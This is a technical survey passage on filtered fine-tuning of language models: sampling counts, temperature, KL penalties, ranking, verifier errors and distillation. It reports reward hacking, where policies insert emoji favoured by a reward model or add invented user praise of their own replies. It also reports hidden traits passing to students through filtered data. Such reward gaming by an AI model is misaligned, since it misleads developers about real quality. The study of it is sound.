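The experiments started from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two replies. One pass of supervised fine-tuning on the 112,000 chosen replies produced the starting policy. The reward model, built on the 3-billion-parameter Open-LLaMA, had a validation accuracy of 75.48%. Removing prompts longer than 256 tokens left 82,147 prompts. Each round drew 2,048 of these, sampled K outputs of up to 128 tokens for each, kept the output with the highest reward for each prompt, and made two training passes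 over the kept outputs.

With K = 32, one round generates 2,048 × 32 = 65,536 outputs and keeps 2,048 of them, about 3%, as training examples. But training converges in fewer rounds when K is larger. At temperature 1.0, it typically took 10 to 12 rounds with K = 32 and 15 to 18 with K = 8. Although K = 32 generates four times as many outputs per round as K = 8, it therefore needed only about 2.7 times as many in total. The runs took 7.05 hours with K = 32 and 5 hours with K = 8.

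The table gives results on 4,608 held-out prompts. The reward comes from the same reward model that selected the training data, so it measures how much the loop raised the score, not how good the replies were. Distinct-2, a measure of variety, is the number of different word pairs divided by the total number of word pairs.

| K | Temperature | KL coefficient | Test reward | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
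| Starting policy | – | – | 0.772 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.198 | 0.230 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.180 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.251 | 0.239 |
| 32 | 0.85 | 0 | 2.329 | 0.245 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.143 | 0.263 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.294 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 2.087 | 0.264 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 2.038 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.029 | 0.260 |

The table has one figure per setting and no spread across runs, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

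### How many outputs to sample

At temperature 0.85, K = 8 raised the reward by 1.41 over the starting policy. Quadrupling K to 32 increased that gain by 0.15, or about 11%.

Dong and colleagues give a bound that explains why the returns diminish. If all scores for a prompt lie in an interval of length $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}[r] + B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}.$$

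The proof takes a few lines. Let $\mu$ be the mean score and $t$ any positive number. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i (r_i-\mu)]} \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_i (r_i-\mu)}\big] \;\leq\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(r_i-\mu)}\big] \;\leq\; K e^{t^2B^2/8}.$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the last uses Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the expected gain is at most $\log K / t + tB^2/8$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{8 \log K}/B$, where it equals $B\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log K}$.

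Increasing K from 8 to 32 raises this limit by 29%, and another 29% increase in the limit requires a K of about 320. The limit is useful only for its rate of growth, because it exceeds $B$ from K = 8 upwards and no gain can exceed $B$. With normally distributed scores, the average gain is 1.42 standard deviations for K = 8, 1.77 for K = 16 and 2.07 for K = 32.

The bound covers a single selection, and repeated rounds could in principle go well beyond it. In RAFT, however, many rounds of fine-tuning recovered only part of the gain from a single selection on the starting policy. Best-of-32 selection from the starting policy at temperature 1.0 scored 3.43, while the policy trained on such selections scored 2.294. For best-of-8, the scores were 2.48 and 2.143.

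Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt as the usual range and warns that too few make the selection noisy. But sampling more outputs per prompt leaves less compute for new prompts. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for KL-regularised training that strongly favours more prompts over more rollouts per prompt when every rollout takes the same compute. Several rollouts per prompt become more worthwhile when prompts are long, because the model processes the prompt once and reuses the result. The bound covers how accurately the samples estimate the training objective, but it does not account for the stricter selection that a larger K produces in best-of-K filtering.

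### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how varied the samples are. At temperature $\lambda$, the model raises each token's probability to the power $1/\lambda$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If one token has probability 0.8 and the only other token has probability 0.2, then at temperature 0.7 the model picks the more likely one 88% of the time.

Sampling at a lower temperature initially gives a training set with higher rewards. Best-of-8 selection from RAFT's starting policy scored 3.41 at temperature 0.7, 2.91 at 0.85 and 2.48 at 1.0. After training, the differences almost vanished, with the three policies scoring 2.198, 2.180 and 2.143 respectively. Dong and colleagues suggest that the more varied data generalised better, since the test reward at temperature 0.7 was much lower than the training reward. Only the run at temperature 1.0 produced a policy with more varied outputs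 than the starting policy, among the best-of-8 runs without a KL term.

Low temperatures reduce variety even without any selection. If fine-tuning exactly reproduced samples drawn at temperature 0.7, the token with probability 0.8 would have probability 0.88 after one round and 0.98 after three. Later rounds would then have fewer alternatives to choose from.

Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the outputs remain sensible, with a larger K to make up for the lost reward. In their tests with K = 32, outputs at temperature 1.0 scored 0.035 lower than those at 0.85 but were more varied. They warn that still higher temperatures can produce random symbols and destabilise training. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual temperature range.

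### A KL term in the score

The optional KL penalty subtracts $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from each output's score before ranking. In the first round the policy and the reference model are identical, so the term is zero for every output. In later rounds it can change which output ranks highest. That output still enters the training set with full weight, so the penalty restrains the policy less directly than a KL term in the training loss would.

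In RAFT's tests with K = 8 and temperature 1.0, larger KL penalty coefficients kept the policy closer to its starting point but lowered the reward, from 2.143 without the penalty to 2.029 at $\beta = 0.1$. Variety and fluency hardly changed. Computing the penalty requires running both the policy and the starting model over every sampled output. On this evidence, the extra computation is worthwhile mainly when the developer has a specific limit on how far the model may move from its starting point.

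### Ranking within a prompt or across prompts

Lambert illustrates two ways of selecting with scores for five prompts and four outputs each:

| Prompt | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Keeping the best output for each prompt gives five examples, one per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring outputs overall gives two examples for prompt 3 and none for prompt 5, and a fixed threshold of 0.65 would select the same five. Lambert notes that selecting the highest scores overall can favour easy prompts.

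Scores from a preference-trained reward model are also difficult to compare across prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if all the scores for a prompt shift by a constant, which can differ between prompts. Suppose a second reward model gives prompt 3 scores that are 0.25 lower and prompt 5 scores that are 0.25 higher. It fits the human comparisons exactly as well as the first, and the best output for each prompt is the same. But the five highest-scoring outputs overall now include two for prompt 5 and none for prompt 3.

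In practice one network scores all prompts, so the constant added to each prompt's scores isn't arbitrary, but comparisons within prompts don't determine it. A fixed cutoff, such as 2.0, may therefore discard all the outputs for a prompt for reasons unrelated to their quality. Developers can avoid this by subtracting the score of a reference output for the same prompt and applying the cutoff to the difference, because the constant cancels. The difference also determines the chance that an annotator prefers the output to the reference. A developer could use such a cutoff to drop prompts on which even the best sample barely improves on the reference.

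Another remedy is to change the preference data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not require both outputs in a comparison to answer the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. If scores are normally distributed, such comparisons also have a larger expected gap between the two outputs' scores, which improves the quality of the annotations. The argument assumes that annotators judge quality on one scale for all prompts, which may not be true when they compare a recipe with medical advice.

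Dong and colleagues ranked outputs within each prompt for this reason, calling comparison across prompts meaningless for their reward model. This made RAFT insensitive to an artificial offset. When they picked about a fifth of the prompts at random, shifted all the scores for each one by a common amount and added random noise, training with K = 32 still performed well. Where scores are comparable across prompts, they consider global ranking more sample-efficient. Global ranking can use a single output per prompt and keep the top 1/K of the batch, but it needs many more prompts. Selecting 2,048 examples at 1 in 32 would take 65,536 prompts in a single round, about 80% of RAFT's supply.

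A verifier has no such difficulty with thresholds, because a pass means the same for every prompt.

### How many outputs to keep

Keeping more outputs per prompt wastes less of the generated text but lowers the average score of the outputs kept. With eight normally distributed scores, keeping the best two instead of the best one lowers that average from 1.42 to 1.14 standard deviations above the mean. A verifier doesn't rank the outputs that pass, so developers often keep them all.

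Duplicates among the selected outputs are a problem. If a low-entropy policy produces the same solution six times, keeping all six gives that solution six times the weight of one produced once, and the next round's samples will be even more alike. Exact copies are easy to remove, but solutions that differ only in wording are harder to detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions deduplicating to one output per prompt as an option, and says that developers mostly settle such choices by experiment and that the literature documents them poorly.

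### Why hard prompts drop out

When a verifier filters the outputs, a prompt with no passing output adds no training data in that round. If the policy succeeds on a prompt 5% of the time, 8 samples contain at least one success with probability $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%, and 32 samples with probability 81%. Reaching 95% takes 59 samples, or 299 if the policy succeeds only 1% of the time.

Easy prompts also contribute more outputs. With 32 samples, a prompt with a 95% success rate yields about 30 correct outputs, while one with a 5% rate yields about 1.6. *DART-Math* (2024) found this bias in a published dataset built by rejection sampling from the MATH competition problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set, but over half of them were missing from the dataset, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the samples. More sampling could have recovered most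 of the missing problems, since the models that *DART-Math* tested produced a correct final answer to more than 99% of the problems in a test subset when given enough attempts.

The bias can grow from round to round, as the model improves most on prompts it already answers well. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) studies this in vision-language models trained on their own verified outputs. One remedy it tests, having the model correct its failed outputs instead of sampling new ones, substantially improved average performance.

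The simplest remedy is to cap the number of outputs kept per prompt. With a cap of 4, the prompt with the 95% success rate contributes 4 outputs and the one with the 5% rate contributes about 1.6 on average, so the ratio falls from 19 to about 2.5. A cap requires no extra generation, but 19% of prompts with a 5% success rate will still have no correct output among 32 samples.

### Giving hard prompts more samples

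*Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) filters mathematical solutions for SFT and gives harder problems exponentially more attempts, for example 2, 10 and 100. With 100 attempts, a prompt with a 5% success rate has a more than 99% chance of yielding at least one success.

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) chooses the number of samples for each prompt to reduce the variance of the training gradient. Let $p_i$ be the success rate on prompt $i$, $n_i$ the number of samples and $G_i$ the typical size of the gradient from a correct output. The variance of the gradient estimate is at most $\sum_i G_i^2/(p_i n_i)$. For a fixed total number of samples, this bound is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$.

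Taken literally, that rule would spend most of the budget on prompts that the model cannot solve or whose answer key is wrong. The method, GVM-RAFT, therefore uses

$$n_i \;\propto\; \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i + \alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.001,\ \beta = 2.$$

When prompts have equal gradients, one with a 5% success rate gets 3.6 times as many samples as one with a 90% rate. Prompts with a success rate of about 3% get the most samples, while those with a 0.1% rate get slightly fewer than those with a 90% rate.

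GVM-RAFT estimates $p_i$ and $G_i$ from a set of pilot samples. With 8 pilot samples, a prompt with a 5% success rate has a 66% chance of producing no successes, in which case its estimated rate is zero and the formula assigns it no further samples. Consistent with this, Yao and colleagues observed that taking more pilot samples moves the budget towards harder prompts.

They tested the method with a verifier on two Qwen2.5-Math models, using the RAFT++ loss and, separately, GRPO. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, was:

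| Training | 1.5B, equal budgets | 1.5B, adaptive | 7B, equal budgets | 7B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ | 36.42 | 39.64 | 49.06 | 49.13 |
| GRPO | 38.11 | 40.42 | 49.07 | 49.86 |

The smaller model gained two to three points, while the larger one scored about the same with or without the method. With RAFT++, Yao and colleagues found that the smaller model also learned two to four times as fast, measured in update steps. The saving in generated text is smaller because the pilot samples are additional generations. The adaptive RAFT++ runs also used a looser upper clipping limit than the ordinary ones, which may account for some of the gain. The GRPO runs did not change the limit, so their gain of 2.3 points on the smaller model is better evidence that the allocation itself helps.

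Other work applies adaptive budgets to online RL. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes the number of samples for each prompt proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the prompt's success rate, within a minimum and a maximum. It estimates $p$ by combining a prior with results from earlier batches, so a prompt without a recent success stays in training. It also multiplies the advantage by $1/\sqrt{p}$, so each prompt has a total weight of $1/p$, which corresponds to maximising the average of $\log p$. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) computes an allocation rule before training and reports consistent improvements over GRPO on several reasoning datasets with the same total number of rollouts.

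### Correct answers reached by luck

The more attempts a prompt needs before an output passes, the less a developer can trust that output. Suppose a policy solves a problem properly with probability $a$, and the verifier wrongly passes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the remaining outputs. The share of passing outputs that are unsound is

$$\frac{(1-a)\,\epsilon}{a + (1-a)\,\epsilon}.$$

If a solution with bad reasoning is accepted with probability $\epsilon = 0.02$, such solutions make up 2% of the accepted outputs for a problem the policy solves half the time, 28% at a 5% success rate and 66% at 1%. Sampling hard prompts more heavily therefore also adds more bad reasoning to the training set.

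In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people checked mathematical solutions that a verifier had passed. They judged 28% unsound for prompts that needed two attempts to produce both a pass and a failure, 35% for prompts that needed three or four, and 49% for prompts that needed five to eight. Two language models used as judges found far fewer, with the stronger one putting the shares at 12%, 18% and 24%. A developer who relies on such a judge may therefore underestimate how many passed solutions are unsound.

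In the same work, Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of passing and failing outputs with the DPO loss. The model averaged 21.7% on five benchmarks with 2 outputs sampled per prompt and 20.7% with 16, even though sampling 16 produced three times as many training pairs. They attribute the decline to lucky guesses. RAFT's reward kept rising with K, the number of outputs sampled per prompt, but it was measured with the same score used to select the outputs.

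Their own method samples two outputs and, if both fail, shows the model its error and the correct answer and asks for a corrected solution. Since a model given the answer can invent steps to justify it, they remove the final answer from the corrected solution, have the model derive it again from the remaining reasoning, and keep the solution only if the answer is the same. The method scored 22.2%, which is hard to distinguish from the 21.7% for plain sampling of two outputs, given a spread of about 0.5 points for each. The check confirms that the written steps lead to the answer, but not that each step is valid.

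For code, developers can strengthen the verifier by adding tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added generated tests and removed problems whose tests were unreliable. On 257 problems, the average false-positive rate fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. The stricter tests also rejected some correct programs, so the procedure dropped any problem where they rejected more than a quarter of the correct solutions.

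### What to inspect before training

The developer can examine the kept outputs before the model learns from them. In an early version of RAFT, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to replies containing emoji and the # sign, and the policy soon began to insert them at random. Dong and colleagues noticed because the filtered dataset quickly became less varied, and they solved the problem by cleaning or deleting the affected examples. Developers can detect such a preference by comparing the kept outputs with all the sampled ones. If a symbol, phrase or format is much more common among the kept outputs, the reward model is scoring it higher.

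Length needs the same comparison. *Co-PatcheR* (2025), which trains small models to repair software, removes examples with excessively long reasoning as well as those with wrong answers, because it found that long reasoning tends to be repetitive and can even cause the model to collapse. Missing reasoning can be a problem too. In the study of image-and-text models, also removing correct answers without reasoning raised the average over three benchmarks from 42.87% to 44.19%, though one of the three fell slightly. Outputs that reach the token limit should be checked for missing endings, since one sample reply from RAFT's starting policy breaks off mid-sentence.

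Counting the kept outputs by prompt success rate shows whether hard prompts have dropped out. Prompts with only one or two passes should be reviewed by hand first, because lucky answers are most common there. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a pattern to look for, in which the solution jumps to a crucial result or the final answer without the reasoning to reach it.

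## Using outputs from other models and from people

The selection rules above apply to scored outputs from any source. For a single prompt, a developer can pool samples from the current policy, its earlier versions, and a stronger model with answers written by people, score them all with one reward model, and fine-tune on the best. Online RL cannot use such a pool directly, because its update is correct only for outputs the policy itself generated.

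### Why online RL needs to know the source

The SFT loss does not include the probabilities of the model that wrote the training text. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes SFT on the outputs of a teacher (a model whose outputs train another model, the student) as off-policy RL in which every token has an advantage of 1.

PPO and GRPO, by contrast, need those probabilities to compute the ratio $\rho$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, warns that the ratio is meaningless if another model wrote the text, because the mathematics assumes that the old policy is an earlier state of the model being trained. It considers such text valid for SFT and DPO.

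A developer who knows the source's probabilities can correct the gradient. If a model $\mu$ wrote the outputs, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta\big],$$

provided $\mu$ gives some probability to every rewarded output that the policy can produce. The ratio is called an importance weight, and it makes each output count as often as the policy would have produced it.

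The correction is right on average but very noisy when the two models differ. Suppose the source solves a problem with algebra 99% of the time and with arithmetic 1% of the time, while the policy does the reverse. Each algebraic solution then has a weight of about 0.01, and each arithmetic solution has a weight of 99. Arithmetic solutions should carry 99% of the weight in a batch of 100 outputs. But 37% of batches contain none, and 26% contain two or more, which gives arithmetic at least twice the total weight it should have.

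Long texts make this worse because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with standard deviation $s$, then $n$ weighted outputs of $T$ tokens carry roughly as much information as $n e^{-Ts^2}$ outputs from the policy itself. For 200 tokens and $s = 0.05$, which might describe a slightly older copy of the policy, 61% of the information remains. With $s = 0.3$, it takes about 66 million outputs to match one from the policy. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem of skewed weights and unstable training, and notes that clipping and KL penalties restrict the update without narrowing the gap between the models. Human writing has no source probabilities, so these weights can't be calculated for it.

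Even a perfect importance-weighting correction would remove much of the reason for using a stronger model. In the earlier example, the other model writes a correct solution with probability 0.1 and the policy writes it with probability 0.001, so its importance weight is 0.01. Filtered fine-tuning gives the solution full weight, so the policy can learn a solution that it would need about 3,000 samples to find with 95% probability. However, filtered fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate whatever the filter selects, so its updates no longer follow the policy gradient.

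### RRHF: ranking a mixed pool

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, combined filtered fine-tuning with a loss that also uses the lower-scoring outputs. For each output $y_i$ in the pool, the method computes the average log-probability per token under the policy:

$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}).$$

With $r_i$ the reward model's score, the ranking loss is

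$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\, p_i - p_j),$$

and training minimises the unweighted sum of this loss and the ordinary SFT loss on the highest-scoring output. The ranking loss penalises the policy whenever it finds a worse output more probable per token than a better one. If three outputs with rewards 2, 1 and 0 have average log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5, only the first two are in the wrong order, and the ranking loss is 0.3. It falls to zero as soon as the order is right, however small the gap.

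The main experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and prompts from HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset that RAFT also used. Most pools held four sampled outputs and the dataset's preferred and rejected replies to the same prompt. Yuan and colleagues call the dataset replies human-written, but Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, say a 52-billion-parameter language model wrote the harmlessness part. Those replies are therefore another model's outputs with human preference labels.

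The table gives results for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Beam search extends several high-probability continuations in parallel, and diverse beam search also penalises continuations that resemble one another. The same reward model ranked the pools and scored the test outputs, so the figures measure how well each run optimised that model's score.

| Setting | Source of the four sampled outputs | Dataset replies | Test reward | Average reward in pool | Average of the best in pool |
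|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | none | yes | −1.31 | −1.50 | −1.28 |
| D | starting model, diverse beam search | no | −1.08 | −1.21 | −1.02 |
| BP | starting model, beam search | yes | −1.03 | −1.31 | −1.00 |
| SP | starting model, random sampling | yes | −0.96 | – | – |
| DP (same as IP-1) | starting model, diverse beam search | yes | −1.02 | −1.30 | −0.95 |
| IP-2 | model trained by IP-1 | yes | −0.96 | −1.13 | −0.77 |
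| IP-3 | model trained by IP-2 | yes | −0.94 | −1.05 | −0.65 |
| OP-32 | current model, replaced every 32 updates | yes | 0.34 | – | – |
| OP-32 with KL penalty | current model, replaced every 32 updates | yes | −0.86 | – | – |

Untrained Alpaca scored −1.18. The paper uses IP-n for the nth round of sampling and training, and OP-k for sampling from a copy of the policy that is at most k updates old.

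**The best output in the pool matters most.** In the runs that sampled only from the starting model, the trained model's reward came close to the average reward of the best output in each pool. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling. Adding the dataset replies to Alpaca's own outputs (D to DP) lowered the pool's average reward from −1.21 to −1.30 but raised the average best from −1.02 to −0.95. The test reward rose from −1.08 to −1.02, a small gain given that three DP runs ranged from −1.05 to −1.01. The gain was larger in a separate test on film reviews, which used a sentiment classifier for the reward. Adding the original reviews' own continuations to GPT-2's samples raised the reward from 0.799 to 0.861. So a weak source can be worth including if it sometimes supplies the best output for a prompt.

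In later rounds the trained model fell further behind the pool's best output, by 0.19 in IP-2 and 0.29 in IP-3, partly because it had learned to add an invented exchange in which a user praises its reply as harmless and helpful. The reward model scored these additions highly in the training pools, but they were cut off in the test.

**Online sampling raised the reward most but needed a KL penalty.** OP-32 reached 0.34 by producing friendly but empty replies full of thanks and offers of help. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the reward to −0.86, still above every offline setting, and the replies stayed reasonably fluent. The online runs took about 30 hours, while the offline runs took 4 to 6 hours for sampling and about the same for training.

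**Without the ranking loss, most of the gain disappeared.** With the BP pool and only the SFT loss, Alpaca reached −1.14, 0.04 higher than the untrained model. The full loss produced a gain of 0.15. RRHF's results are therefore weak evidence for filtered fine-tuning without a ranking loss.

**RRHF and PPO performed about equally when both started from Alpaca.** PPO scored −1.03, while RRHF averaged −1.03 with DP and −0.96 with SP. RRHF scored 0.06 higher than PPO when both started from a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred replies. It scored 0.28 higher when both started from plain LLaMA, but its text became much less fluent. In 100 human comparisons between RRHF with DP and PPO, annotators preferred RRHF 27 times and PPO 25 times, with 48 ties. They preferred RRHF to the dataset's better replies by 59 to 11. Yuan and colleagues took PPO's settings from an example for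 a different model, so better settings might have improved PPO's results.

A later test found that PPO did much better than RRHF. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the same kind of dialogue and scored the resulting models with a reward model that no method had used in training. RRHF scored 0.523, slightly below the SFT model's 0.532, while PPO scored 0.718. The study's three improvements to PPO explain little of the difference, since PPO scored 0.706 without them. When GPT-4 judged the responses, RRHF won 29% of comparisons with the SFT model and lost 34%, while PPO won 58% and lost 13%.

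Yuan and colleagues also trained Wombat, a version of Alpaca, on pools containing two answers from ChatGPT and one each from text-davinci-003 (an earlier OpenAI model), LLaMA and Alpaca. ChatGPT ranked the answers, including its own. On 80 test questions, Wombat scored 612 points, against 574 for an Alpaca model trained only on answers from ChatGPT, the strongest model in the pool. The two models also used different losses, so the ranked mixture may not explain the whole difference.

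### Learning from a stronger model

RAFT uses the plain SFT loss, so its distillation test is a cleaner case. Dong and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-2.7B, a small open model, once on its own selected outputs and once on outputs selected during a RAFT run on LLaMA-7B with 32 samples per prompt. Both runs used the same reward model.

| Model | Test reward | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B before training | −1.23 | 0.237 |
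| Trained on its own selected outputs | 0.210 | 0.221 |
| Trained on LLaMA-7B's selected outputs | 0.739 | 0.229 |

Training on the larger model's outputs gave the student a higher reward and reduced the variety of its outputs less. But the student's final reward was only about equal to its teacher's starting reward (0.772), far below the 2.329 that LLaMA-7B reached with these settings.

Part of the advantage may come from human feedback. LLaMA-7B, the teacher, had first undergone SFT on replies people preferred, and GPT-Neo had not, so the teacher's outputs also passed on some of what it had learned from those replies. Giving both models the same SFT stage would separate this effect from that of the teacher's greater ability.

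For Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models released in 2023, Meta sampled and filtered outputs only from the 70-billion-parameter model, then fine-tuned the smaller models on the selected outputs. Meta published no comparison with smaller models trained on their own outputs.

### Keeping earlier versions' outputs

In its early rounds of filtered fine-tuning, Meta trained each version of Llama 2-Chat only on samples from the version before. The models improved overall, but the third version was worse than its predecessors at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data. It reported that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but gave no figures.

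A reward model can select only from the samples it is given, so adding samples from earlier versions of the language model can restore good examples that the latest version rarely produces. Suppose an early version writes a properly rhymed poem in 20% of attempts and the latest version in 2%. The probability that eight samples include at least one such poem is 83% for the early version and 15% for the latest. The early samples therefore help if the reward model recognises good rhymes. If the reward model has changed between rounds, the developer must rescore the old samples, because scores from different reward models are not on the same scale.

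### Own outputs and stronger models' outputs under one reward model

A stronger model's outputs can raise a reward without improving the student by other measures. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the source of the outputs while using the same reward model to choose among them. They trained six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with the DPO loss, using 10,000 prompts each time. For each prompt, the reward model selected the best and worst outputs from one of three pools: the model's own outputs, outputs from six models of similar size including itself, or outputs from eleven models, consisting of those six, GPT-4o, and four models of about 70 billion parameters or comparable strength.

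General ability barely depended on the pool. For each model, the average score over five benchmarks, rounded to two decimals, was the same with all three pools: 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.50 for Mistral-7B and 0.63 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, and are a weak measure of how well a model writes a reply.

Safety did depend on which model produced the training outputs. Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and measured how often each model gave one. Models trained on their own outputs gave the fewest harmful answers, followed by those trained on the mixed pools. The worst results came from automatically treating a stronger model's answer as preferred and the student's as rejected, without a reward model. With GPT-4o as the preferred source, the training loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. A linear classifier could also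 easily tell preferred from rejected answers, which suggests that the student learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what made an answer safe.

This explanation depends on the contrastive loss. DPO trains the student to widen the gap in likelihood between two outputs, so the student can lower the loss by learning any consistent difference between their sources. Plain SFT trains only on the selected output, so the result may not carry over to filtered fine-tuning. Evidence from code is consistent with this. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from a competition dataset solved none of the test problems and often wrote meaningless code, while the SFT model solved 15.2%.

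*CroCo* (2026) also found an advantage for a model's own outputs with DPO. EuroLLM-9B improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own outputs. When it trained on outputs from a 3-billion-parameter model, it gained at most 1.7 points and often did not improve. *CroCo* attributes the gap to the source of the outputs and not to their quality, but the experiment cannot rule out quality as a cause because the other model was much smaller.

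None of these experiments compares self-generated data with data from a stronger model while using the same reward model and the plain SFT loss for both. RAFT's distillation test comes closest, and its results favour the stronger model's data, but it reports only reward, fluency and variety.

### Reward models that favour a source

A reward model may give one source higher scores for its style, length or formatting. In RRHF's experiments, the reward model gave an average score of −1.18 to replies from Alpaca without further training and −1.24 to the dataset's preferred replies. Alpaca's replies may have been better, or the reward model may have just scored their style higher, and the rewards alone are not enough to tell which.

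Best-of-K selection amplifies even a modest bias in the reward model. Suppose two equally good sources each supply four outputs per prompt, with normally distributed scores. If the reward model adds half a standard deviation to one source's scores, that source supplies the highest-scoring output for 69% of prompts. Fine-tuning then teaches the policy that source's style, and the same bias raises the scores of the next round's samples. A verifier that checks only the final answer avoids this bias.

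### Outputs that the student finds improbable

Text from a source very different from the student contains more tokens to which the student assigns low probability. These tokens add the most to the SFT loss, and fitting them requires larger changes to the model. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) cites earlier findings that imitating a distribution far from the student's own can weaken generalisation and cause forgetting. With DPO, the rejected outputs may also contain mistakes that the student would never make, so training is partly wasted on suppressing them.

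*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) measured how much general ability a 1.7-billion-parameter student model lost when trained on a finance task without a reward filter. Training on the reference answers, which were furthest from the student's own outputs, produced both the largest finance gain (28.1 points) and the largest loss of general ability (8.7 points). Training on a teacher's outputs raised the finance score by 24.5 points and lowered general ability by 5.7. When the student began each answer and the teacher supplied feedback on that text, the finance score rose by 25.3 points and general ability fell by 2.6.

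A developer can make the training data more like the student's own outputs before training. Zhao and colleagues keep the student's solution to a mathematics problem when it is correct. When it is wrong, they have the student try again with guidance, and they use an expert's solution only if that fails too. They report consistent gains over ordinary SFT on five mathematics benchmarks. The method requires a way to check correctness, and if the guidance reveals the answer, the student may invent reasoning to fit it, as mentioned earlier.

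### Traits that pass through the filter

A teacher's outputs can carry preferences that no reader would notice in them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the central experiment as follows:

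1. Give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction) such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. Discard every completion that contains anything other than numbers in the required format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining completions with the SFT loss, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted copy.

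The student often named the teacher's animal. The effect was stronger for politicians. One politician's name made up 78% of the student's answers, compared with about 0.06% of the control student's. A statistical classifier could hardly tell one teacher's number sequences from the control's, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50.

The effect also varied by model and trait in the replications. Van der Weijden and colleagues tested three models and found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral. For some animals, training Qwen on numbers generated by a model that favoured the animal made Qwen less likely to name it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a system prompt in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

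Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found weak transfer between different base models. Outputs from earlier versions of the policy therefore carry more of this risk than outputs from an unrelated model. The same is true of outputs that the current policy generates with a special system prompt, if the developer removes the prompt before training.

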